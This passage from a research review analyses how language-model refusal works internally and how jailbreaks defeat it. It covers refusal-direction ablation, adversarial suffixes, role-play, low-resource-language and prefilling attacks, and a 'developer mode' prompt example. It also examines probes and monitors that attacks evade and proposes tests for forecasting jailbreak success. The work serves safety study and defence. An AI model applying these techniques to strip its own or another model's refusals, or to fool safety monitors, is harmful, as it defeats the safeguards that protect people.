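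Results for more recent models are mixed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined models' replies to harmful requests when they did not call an external tool. Between 1.7% and 24.5% of these replies from Gemma-4-31B were harmful, depending on the language, with the highest share in Igbo. Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful replies of this kind in any of the seven languages, though it produced harmful output after calling a tool. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across seven languages and 97.84% harmless replies overall. Seven languages are too few to rule out a weakness in a language like Bashkir.

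### The verdict on translation attacks

The internal explanation for translation attacks came after the attacks were known. *Jailbroken* gave the useful warning, three months before Yong and colleagues tested them. The refusal direction gave no warning because it didn't indicate which languages would activate it.

There is strong evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim that refusal in well-resourced languages depends on a shared direction, but this doesn't explain why translation attacks work. They attribute the attacks' success to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which fits their own data badly on two of three models. The later finding that harmful requests score too low along the direction is a better explanation, though in some languages the models still comply after researchers raise the score.

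Wang and colleagues reported the weakness in Yoruba alongside the shared direction and never predicted equal safety across languages, so the verdict is not "contradicted". Anyone who had predicted equal safety from the shared direction alone would have been wrong.

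## 2025 to 2026: from one refusal direction to several mechanisms

The translation results suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This is hard to describe with one direction, because a single score would have to measure both harm and refusal. Starting in February 2025, researchers revised the account Arditi and colleagues had published in 2024. Some found more directions that control refusal, and others split refusal into separate steps. These revisions would have made jailbreaks easier to anticipate if they had pointed to attacks the original account missed.

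### A cone of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues had subtracted average activations and kept the candidate direction that worked best. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead started from a random direction and used gradients to improve it. They rewarded a direction if removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left replies to harmless ones unchanged, and if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

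They tried this on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Removing the new directions worked about as well as removing the old ones, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, where Arditi and colleagues had seen scores fall, the drop was 40% smaller on average. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 61.1% to 56.7% with the new method and to 52.8% with the old one.

The researchers then looked for sets of directions, which they call *cones*. A cone consists of every mixture of a few basic directions in amounts that are zero or more. If the basic directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone also contains (0.6, 0.8, 0). To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured how well removing each one jailbroke the model. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller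 models.

A cone might act through only one mechanism. Its basic directions are at right angles, but later layers can still mix them, so removing one can weaken another. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving (3, 5.5). If a researcher removes the first direction beforehand, the activation becomes (0, 4) and the second number stays at 4 instead of rising to 5.5.

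Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They call two directions *representationally independent* if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer they check. They found several directions that were roughly independent of the original one and of each other. Removing any of them still suppressed refusal, though each new one worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the original direction.

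To check whether text alone could affect an independent direction, they also ran the adversarial-suffix search with an extra reward for lowering the model's score along that direction. The resulting suffixes did lower it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But the search also rewarded suffixes that made the model begin its reply agreeably, so the lower score may not have caused the jailbreaks.

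These suffixes count as "built from the account", although they came from a 19-month-old search method with only the target changed. Like the single direction, the cones gave no reason to try attacks in ordinary wording, such as putting a request in another tense or language.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In July 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (not the group behind the weak-to-strong attack), drew a different distinction, between how a model represents harmfulness and how it represents refusal. The researchers had noticed that chat models refuse far less often without the marker tokens that normally follow a user's message. This suggested that refusal forms partly at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

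Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token before the reply. Harm and refusal usually go together, so they studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations for these requests tended to resemble those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless, at the end of the request, but those for other requests with the same outcome, answered or refused, just before the reply. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to the researchers' slides.

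Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers used a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The normal answer for harmless requests is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

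The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, though the unchanged "No" is weaker evidence. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary post, one reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The reply was that the refusal direction may just make refusal-like words more probable. If so, it would produce "No" whatever the model had concluded about the request. The slides support this explanation, because adding the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was about making a bomb.

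Zhao and colleagues then examined adversarial suffixes, persuasive prompts and jailbreak templates. Overall, these attacks lowered the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong. On Qwen2, a classifier based on the harm signal detected 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harm signal largely unchanged.

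Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Knowing without Acting*, that recognising harm and refusing are independent in a model's deeper layers. If so, strengthening the harm signal should change how a model interprets a prompt without making it refuse. They tested this on 100 ambiguous prompts. Llama-3.1-8B behaved as predicted, interpreting 42% of the prompts as harmful but refusing fewer than one in ten of those. But Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B interpreted 74% and 96% as harmful, and refused over 93% of those. Recognition and refusal therefore look more connected than independent, though the connection can fail.

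*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives the clearest example of a separation between recognizing harmful requests and refusing them. It probes Codestral-Mamba-7B, a non-transformer programming model with little safety training. A probe could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet the model rarely refused. Strengthening its refusal direction produced broken text before it produced a refusal.

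A model can therefore recognise harm without refusing, and a jailbreak can succeed without disguising the request. *Representation Engineering* had already hinted at this in 2023. All the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues analysed were public before their paper, so the verdict is "explained afterwards". Knowing that the connection between recognising harm and refusing can fail also doesn't reveal which prompts will break it.

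### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, give professional advice, do things the model cannot do, and answer questions with missing information. The researchers extracted a direction for each kind from 32 requests that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

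When the researchers added the directions, however, they all had similar effects. On a test set of 200 prompts, each of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion, while one from requests that treated the model as a person made Gemma stress that it was not human. Adding directions this strongly makes a model refuse nearly everything, which could hide differences between them, but the paper describes a similar pattern at lower strengths.

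Removing directions gave a less clear result. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests, across all 11 kinds, that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals only | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The paper takes this as evidence that refusals share a core that no single kind of refusal captures well. Some of the low figures make sense, because a direction for safety refusals shouldn't stop a model from saying that a question is incomplete. But 1.8% is surprisingly low, since the paper also reports that removing this direction largely eliminated safety refusals.

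A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Klerings and colleagues used to find a grammar feature, gave a similar result. The 11 directions shared a small set of features, and each also drew on features specific to a subject or style. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) had found a comparable structure for harm itself. Each of 55 types of harm had its own direction, but together these directions occupied a low-dimensional space with one dominant direction.

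This work explains variety in refusals much better than variety in jailbreaks. It doesn't identify a type of prompt that would avoid the common core.

### Where role play breaks the connection

Role-play prompts were popular before *Jailbroken* came out in 2023. In August 2026, Chowdhury, Chang and Li traced what happens to the harm signal in such prompts in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They took 920 harmful requests from two public sets and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic and form. They placed both versions in four role-play settings and tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model and request set, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but on average only 0% to 10.4% of the same requests inside role play.

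To measure the signal, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If *r* is this difference for plain requests and *δ* is the difference inside role play, the share that survives is

(*δ* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*).

For *r* = (3, 4) and *δ* = (3, 0), the result is 9/25 = 0.36, so about a third of the original signal remains.

In the later layers of three models, when role play got the model to comply, 0.75 to 0.80 of the signal remained at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the tokens just before the reply. When the model refused despite the role play, 0.26 to 0.30 remained at those later tokens. Most of the signal just before the reply therefore disappears even when the attack fails, and the difference between success and failure is fairly small.

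Most of the plain requests came with a short system prompt that the role-play versions lacked, which is a flaw in the comparison. But Gemma-2-9B had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern.

Adding the missing signal back just before the reply restored refusal for every request in some settings, but the researchers had chosen and tested those settings on the same requests. A more convincing experiment used 258 held-out pairs of requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads with those heads' output on a prompt without the fictional scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6), and replacing random heads did not have this effect.

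Such edits are too imprecise to serve as a defence, because shifting the models' activations to counteract the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

The most practical finding is that adding the scenario to a role-play prompt that already had the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 points. Adding a persona as well raised it by only another 12.4. A tester could use this to decide which parts of a prompt to vary, but the finding came from trying the combinations and reading the replies, not from the internal measurements.

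### One explanation for each jailbreak

The same jailbreak can work on a request about violence and fail on one about hacking. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore explains each successful jailbreak separately. Its method, LOCA, compares a plain request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. LOCA then copies features, one at a time, from the model's processing of the plain request into its processing of the jailbreak, until the reply begins with the first token of the original refusal.

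LOCA chooses each change by estimating

(effect of the feature on the output) × (difference in the feature between the two prompts),

separately for every token. This resembles the way Park and colleagues scored connections for the past-tense attack, but LOCA recalculates the estimates after every change, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

Kumar and Ahuja drew their examples from 10,800 attacks of 35 types. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes were enough on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine changes in its later layers. The number of jailbreaks behind these averages is unclear because the paper describes 225 suitable examples for Llama and a sample of 140 for Gemma, but the caption to its main results gives 50. The researchers also found cases where the first token matched but the rest of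 the reply wasn't a refusal.

In one example, a prompt told Llama that it was in a special developer mode and asked how to get firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal by strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless coding questions. The prompt may therefore have worked partly by making the request resemble one for programming help. The explanation in layer 3 was less clear. Restoring the refusal there took five changes, and Kumar and Ahuja could not explain why the last one strengthened a feature for harmless questions.

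LOCA can explain a jailbreak only after it has worked. Many such explanations together might reveal features that jailbreaks often exploit, which testers could then target, but Kumar and Ahuja did not try this.

### Refuted or refined?

Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing an independent direction, which left the original refusal direction undisturbed, often made the model answer. This is the best argument against the single-direction account, because the removal should have had no effect if refusal depended only on the original direction.

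*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a result that fits the account poorly. Llama-3.1-8B answered prompts that a second language model had reworded, even though they scored high along the refusal direction just before the reply. However, the score was measured at layer 27 of 32, within the last fifth of the layers, which Arditi and colleagues had excluded when choosing their direction. Chua and colleagues may therefore have measured something with less control over refusal.

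However, one direction still accounts for most of refusal. It took four independent directions to outperform it in Gemma 2 2B, and the 11 directions for different kinds of refusal behaved like a single control when researchers added them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts markedly reduce the similarity between a model's activations and the original refusal direction, as the single-direction account implies. The independent directions may also be less distinct than they seem, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the original direction.

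Later work seems to have refined the single-direction account. Other mechanisms also control refusal, but removing one direction is still an effective way to switch it off. Separating harm from refusal also helps show what that direction represents, which Arditi and colleagues had left open.

### Sorting attacks by the stage they disrupt

The newer work suggests that a model refuses in three stages: it recognises harm, turns that recognition into a refusal, and produces the refusal as text. Chua and colleagues used the harm and refusal signals to sort three known attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns on Qwen2.5-7B. A persona prompt lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Having a language model reword the request lowered the harm signal, and hiding the request in code lowered both.

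The harm signal returned once the model was writing the harmful answer, though less strongly for the code attack. By then it was too late to change the reply. Chua and colleagues trained the models to activate both signals together, before and during the reply. This cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. The training also included ordinary refusals of harmful requests, so linking the signals may account for only part of the reduction.

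The table combines their results with those from other studies.

| Attack | Public by | Stage it mainly disrupts | Evidence for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by a language model | 2023 | Recognising harm | Chua and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gradual conversation | April 2024 | Recognising harm | Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Hiding the request in code | 2024 | Recognising harm and turning it into refusal | Chua and colleagues, 2026 |
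| Role play | Mid-2023 | Turning recognition into refusal | Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026 |
| Persuasion | 2024 | Turning recognition into refusal, in most cases | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 |
| Low-resource languages | October 2023 | Turning recognition into refusal; in the weakest languages, recognition too | Aziz and colleagues, 2026 |
| Past tense | July 2024 | Probably turning recognition into refusal | Klerings and colleagues, 2026 |
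| Adversarial suffixes | July 2023 | Disputed | Arditi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Prefilling | October 2023 | Producing the reply | Qi and colleagues, 2024; Kwon, 2026 |

Every attack in the table was public before researchers had the evidence to classify it. Some of the classifications are also uncertain, because a weak harm signal may only mean that the probe or direction fits plain requests better than unusual ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for gradual conversations.

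The boundary between the last two stages is also unclear. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip layers, describes two prompts that a probe at layer 16 strongly identified as harmful. Changing whether the model ran a single later layer was enough to reverse its refusal. This places the failure after recognition but doesn't show exactly where.

Like the two categories in *Jailbroken*, the three stages are a weak forecasting tool because almost any new jailbreak will fit one of them. Some attackers have started from the newer accounts. Wu and colleagues designed an attack that edits activations to remove refusal while leaving recognition intact, which counts as "built from the account". *SpecCloak* (2026) draws on the same separation between recognition and refusal to study harmful coding requests presented as engineering specifications.

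The stages are more useful for choosing a defence. A monitor that measures the harm signal at the request has a good chance of catching role-play jailbreaks, because the signal stays strong there even though little of it remains just before the reply. The monitor is likely to miss rewordings that lower the signal at the request, so a developer would need to check the reply as the model writes it to catch those.

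## 2024 to 2026: forecasting attack success from activations

Since late 2024, researchers have tried to forecast whether a jailbreak will work by reading a model's activations before it replies. This is a harder test of an internal explanation of refusal than sorting jailbreaks by the stage of refusal they disrupt, which researchers can do only after the jailbreaks succeed.

Forecasting an attack's success from activations is a narrower task than anticipating the attack. A prompt has no activations until the model processes it, so the forecaster needs the finished prompt and cannot identify a kind of input that nobody has thought of. But forecasts can still show whether an explanation of refusal extends to attacks it was not based on.

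Two papers that did not study jailbreaks show that a model's internals can predict its behavior in simpler settings. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules fitted the training data equally well. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar ones. Removing those patterns sometimes showed that they had been suppressing the rule they predicted, so a measurement can predict a behavior well without simply causing it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead uses known causes of a model's behavior to predict whether it will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs in five tasks.

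### Forecasts for familiar attacks

The most direct test on jailbreaks is *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, which Kirch, Weisser and colleagues first posted in November 2024 and later revised. They applied 35 attack methods, including forced openings, altered spelling and long lists of examples, to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, which may include the 300 unaltered requests, since 35 times 300 is only 10,500. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and had a judge program label each reply.

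Most jailbreak methods failed on most requests. The median method succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-3.2-3B and 26% to Ministral-8B. The best method for each model differed, and its success rate ranged from 14% to over 90% across models.

Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed from the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. They balanced the data so that half the attempts had succeeded and random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They trained the probes on 80% of the attempts, covering every method, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy exceeded 80% on Ministral and the two Llama models, and was at least 70% on Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

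Some of this accuracy could come from recognising the attack method. Suppose one method works on 40% of 300 requests and another works on 2% of the same requests. Together they produce 126 successes, 120 of them from the stronger method. A balanced dataset adds 126 failures, about 48 from the stronger method and 78 from the weaker one. Guessing "success" for every prompt from the stronger method and "failure" for the rest would be right for about 198 of the 252 prompts, or 79%, without using activations. Kirch and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing, which is a much weaker baseline.

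### Leaving one attack out

Knowing how well each familiar method works doesn't help with a new one. To see how probes handle an unfamiliar method, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine and tested the probes on the tenth. They repeated this until each method had been left out.

Average accuracy on the missing method was typically under 70% and often fell below 50%. Only a few probes exceeded 80%. The probes did consistently better only on Ministral, which the researchers describe as a model without safety fine-tuning. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a model with little tendency to refuse offers fewer distinct ways to get past refusal.

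A probe that scores 35% on a balanced test set has learned something related to attack success, but with the relationship reversed. It predicts success more often for failed attacks than for successful ones. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, as would one that gave every prompt the same label because its cut-off was badly placed.

For example, a probe might learn from nine methods that prompts resembling fiction tend to succeed. If the tenth method hides requests in code, and a fictional style makes the code harder for the model to follow, prompts resembling fiction will tend to fail instead. Reversing the probe's predictions would raise its accuracy from 35% to 65%, but researchers would have to run the attack first to know that they should reverse them.

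Unbalanced test sets and small samples can also produce low scores. If 90% of attempts with the missing method failed, a probe that always predicted success would score 10% without having reversed anything, so the test set must be balanced too. The best method against Llama-3.2-3B worked on 14% of 300 requests, or about 42, so a balanced test set for it could contain at most 84 attempts. The standard error of a 50% score would then be about 5.5 percentage points, so a score of 45% could easily be due to chance. Low scores across several methods and models are harder to attribute to chance.

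Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features, which fits the evidence for several refusal mechanisms. They acknowledge that the attacks might share a feature their probes could not detect.

The probes found features that influence refusal. Shifting activations towards what the best probes associated with successful jailbreaks nearly doubled the share of plain harmful requests that the models answered. Shifting them the other way reduced harmful answers about as much as safety fine-tuning did. As with the refusal direction, the researchers could control behaviour much better than they could forecast the effect of a new kind of prompt.

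### What probes respond to

Research on a related task, classifying requests as malicious or harmless, suggests why probes transfer badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied refusal in 14 languages, tested probes trained for this task. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the collections used in training. On unfamiliar collections, one probe for Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in another set. Both sets contain only harmful requests, so 50% is not the chance level.

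A classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets. The researchers also replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned a lot about how malicious requests are phrased.

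Using closely matched conversations for testing and training can expose this problem and partly fix it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. In the usual test, a typical probe scored an attacked conversation above a clean one 99% of the time. This fell to 87% when the clean conversation matched the attacked one except for the attack. Adding such matched conversations to the training data raised it to 98%, at least in applications the probe had been trained on.

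In *BASIS* (2026), probes for Qwen3-8B trained on one of six types of prompt injection also detected the other five. Their log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was typically 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for always answering "50%". But these probes detected whether an injection was present, which is easier than predicting whether it would work.

Signals that detect harm can be poor predictors of whether a jailbreak will succeed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks tend to get lower internal harmfulness scores than failed ones. This makes sense if the model uses a similar signal to decide what to refuse, because the prompts that get through would then tend to be the low-scoring ones. In one test, a cut-off intended to flag 1% of harmless prompts caught 3% of the harmful prompts in a collection of jailbreaks, while a cut-off chosen with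 hindsight would have caught 25%. The first cut-off caught no encoded requests, because the signal was absent.

### The best positive case

Forecasts have done better within a single family of attacks. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix drew attention away from the harmful request. In June 2025, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tested the same idea on about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, pairing them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Although each suffix was optimised for only one request, most worked on over 2% of the 741, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The paper calls this share a suffix's *universality*.

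The paper measures *hijacking* as, roughly, how much of the attention output just before the reply comes from the suffix. Calculating it requires running the model on the prompt but not generating a reply. Among 350 suffixes for Gemma, the rank correlation between hijacking and universality was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. Among 100 suffixes for Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.74.

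The relationship persisted when the researchers measured hijacking only on prompts that Gemma had refused, so the measure does more than detect that a particular attack is succeeding. The measure also worked when they compared the suffixes on just one harmful request.

These correlations are moderate. At 0.55, hijacking accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks. The figures may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the layer using separate requests but apparently the same suffixes.

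The causal tests are more impressive. The researchers created suffixes with stronger hijacking and compared their universality with that of ordinary suffixes. They also suppressed hijacking inside the models and repeated a set of attacks, chosen so that 60% had originally succeeded. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Average universality, ordinary → strengthened | Attack success rate, before → after suppression |
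|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2 → 20.9 | 60.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 → 38.6 | 60.0 → 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 → 9.5 | 60.0 → 23.7 |

Suppression lowered scores on tests of usefulness and knowledge by at most about two percentage points. The strengthened suffixes count as "built from the account". Suffixes in general still count as "explained afterwards". However, ranking them without reading any replies is a forecast, though only for one kind of attack.

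Ball and colleagues ran a similar test with the refusal direction, using 10,000 suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a request activated the direction, how far the suffix pushed the activation away from it, and how far the suffix moved the activation in other directions. Together these measurements accounted for 69% of the variation in attack success on Qwen2.5-3B but 19% on Llama-3.2-1B. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% on every model. These figures measure how well a statistical model fitted the data, not how well it forecast new cases.

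One follow-up experiment came closer to a forecast. It reworded requests, measured how the score along the refusal direction changed, and tested whether suffixes then worked more often. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Both are in the expected direction, but the change in score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in suffix success on Qwen and about 3% on Llama 3.2. The refusal direction would therefore give a tester little help in choosing promising rewordings.

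### A defence tested on unseen attacks

Another way to test whether attacks share a mechanism is to train a defence on some of them and try it on others. Obidov, Yu and colleagues did this in November 2026 with *AttentionSwitch*, which strengthens or weakens the output of selected attention heads while the model reads a prompt. They trained it on as few as 30 examples, half of them harmless. The harmful ones were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes.

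They then tested five models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on nine types of attack, counting plain requests as one. Six of the types were absent from the training. With the defence, the average refusal rate for harmful prompts rose from 71.2% to 96.6%, while refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose only from 8.6% to 10.1%. The table shows percentage refusal rates for the two models that refused the fewest harmful prompts without the defence.

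| Attack | In training? | DeepSeek-7B, before → after | OpenChat-3.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Yes | 93.2 → 100.0 | 68.5 → 99.2 |
| Human-written jailbreak | Yes | 43.8 → 72.8 | 48.9 → 74.0 |
| Adversarial suffix | Yes | 58.3 → 93.2 | 35.3 → 94.9 |
| Five other gradient-based searches (average) | No | 64.4 → 96.3 | 41.2 → 94.8 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | No | 37.9 → 81.3 | 30.2 → 82.1 |

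Five of the six unseen attacks use a model's gradients to search for effective text, as the suffix attack does, so the defence's training had already included a similar attack. The sixth, repeated rewriting, works differently, and the improvement against it was large but less complete. Human-written jailbreaks remained the hardest type even though the training included them, probably because they vary so much. With 120 training examples, the models still refused over 94% of them.

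Obidov and colleagues also let attackers adapt suffixes and rewritten prompts to the defended models. The defended models refused 85.2% of the time on average, compared with 59.2% for undefended models under the same attacks. For this test, they had trained the defence only on harmless requests and plain harmful ones, so both attacks were new to it.

This is better evidence of transfer than Kirch and colleagues found, but defending against attacks is easier than forecasting which ones will succeed. A defence can work by making a model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general, without identifying which attacks would have worked. The tests also included no translations, past-tense questions or long conversations.

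### Forecasts from replies alone

A forecast from activations is most useful if it beats one that anyone could make from a model's replies. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) developed a forecaster based on replies. They collected replies from 82 models to 2,622 prompts and used 79 of the models for prediction.

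The method sends a new model a few of the prompts and converts each reply into numbers that represent its meaning. It then places the model on a map where models with similar replies are close together, and estimates its attack success rate from its neighbours' rates. In repeated trials, the researchers treated 50 models as known and forecast the rates of the other 29.

Combining the map with the new model's own success rate on the sampled prompts gave the best results. This identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.84 using ten prompts and about 0.94 using 50, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25.

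Much of this accuracy comes from trying some attacks. Adding the map to the direct test reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. Surprisingly, maps based on replies to harmless prompts were about as useful as those based on a typical category of harmful ones, so a model's general way of answering evidently helps predict how easily it can be jailbroken.

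Helm and colleagues forecast a model's overall attack success rate, whereas Kirch and colleagues forecast whether individual attempts succeed, so comparing their results cannot show which approach is better. The closest counterpart that uses activations is *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, by Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025). They tested 33 attack strategies on 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters to study when a jailbreak that works on one model will also work on another.

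To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of the models is

(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model).

If two models each have 1,000,000 pairs and share 500,000 of them, their similarity is 500,000/1,500,000, or about 0.33. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No two very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar models showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

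Only half of this forecast comes from activations. The other half is the strength of each jailbreak, which is measured by judging the first model's replies. Angell and colleagues did not compare their measure with one based on how similar the models' replies are, and Helm and colleagues did not use activations. Two models with similar activations probably also write similar replies, so it is unclear whether activations improve the forecast. Researchers could find out by running both methods on the same open models and attacks.

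### From small models to deployed systems

Kirch and colleagues' probes and the hijacking study used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Helm and colleagues needed only replies, so they could include commercial models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those are far behind the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models, so only the developers could run activation-based tests on their best systems.

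A deployed system may also have a separate filter, as with OpenAI's o1 models, that blocks a prompt the model would have answered. Helm and colleagues counted such blocks as refusals, so their forecasts cover the whole service. A probe that reads only the model's activations would forecast that these attacks succeed, even though the filter blocks them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is one of the few papers to describe probes designed for a commercial system. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they performed about as well as language-model classifiers with far less computation. No single design was best for every change in input type, and adversarial attacks got past every method more than 1% of the time. The probes do not forecast whether a jailbreak will succeed, but the paper shows that developers have the access and tools to attempt such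 forecasts.

### What a fair test would need

No published study seems to have registered a forecast based on a model's internals before anyone ran the jailbreak in question. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* fixed some choices about its data before running the models, which prevents one kind of selective reporting, but it didn't commit to predictions about future attacks.

In a fair test, the forecasters would first publish their probe, the layer it reads and any cut-off, and could not adjust them afterwards. Other people would then choose the attacks, preferably ones first published after the probe. The attacks should come from different families, since several gradient-based searches would mostly test the same idea. The harmful requests should also be new. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) points out that if a detector is trained and tested on the same datasets, leaving an attack type out of training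 does not show whether it works on other datasets.

Everyone would also have to agree on the judge and the number of attempts, because more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake, as Nguyen and colleagues note. If a judge mislabels 4% of failed replies as successes, the chance of at least one false success in 20 failed replies is 56%. A forecaster who correctly predicted that an attack would fail on a given request would then appear wrong more often than right.

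A forecast based on activations should be compared with forecasts made without looking inside the model. Those could use the attack's success rate on other models, the words in the prompt, or reasoning like that in *Jailbroken* about which inputs safety training does not cover. The most useful comparison is between the best forecast made without activations and the same forecast with activations added.

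Forecasts should be probabilities, because "70% likely" and "99% likely" are different warnings. The *Brier score* is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. If an attack's true chance of success is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging does not pay.

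In this invented example, two forecasters consider four new attacks. An attack counts as working if it raises the success rate by at least 20 percentage points over unaltered requests.

| Attack | Did it work? | Behavioural forecast | Forecast with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request written as a recipe | Yes | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Request written in verse | Yes | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Request with its words reversed | No | 0.4 | 0.1 |
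| Request in legal jargon | No | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.16** | **0.12** |

The behavioural forecaster is off by 0.4 each time, so its mean squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. With activations, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.1175. Both errors are lower than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5, and the activations seem to help.

A single confident mistake would cancel that advantage. If the forecast with activations had given legal jargon a probability of 0.9, its score would have been 0.23, worse than the behavioural forecast's. A probe will make this kind of mistake if the relationship it has learned is reversed in a new attack family, as appears to have happened with some probes in Kirch and colleagues' tests.

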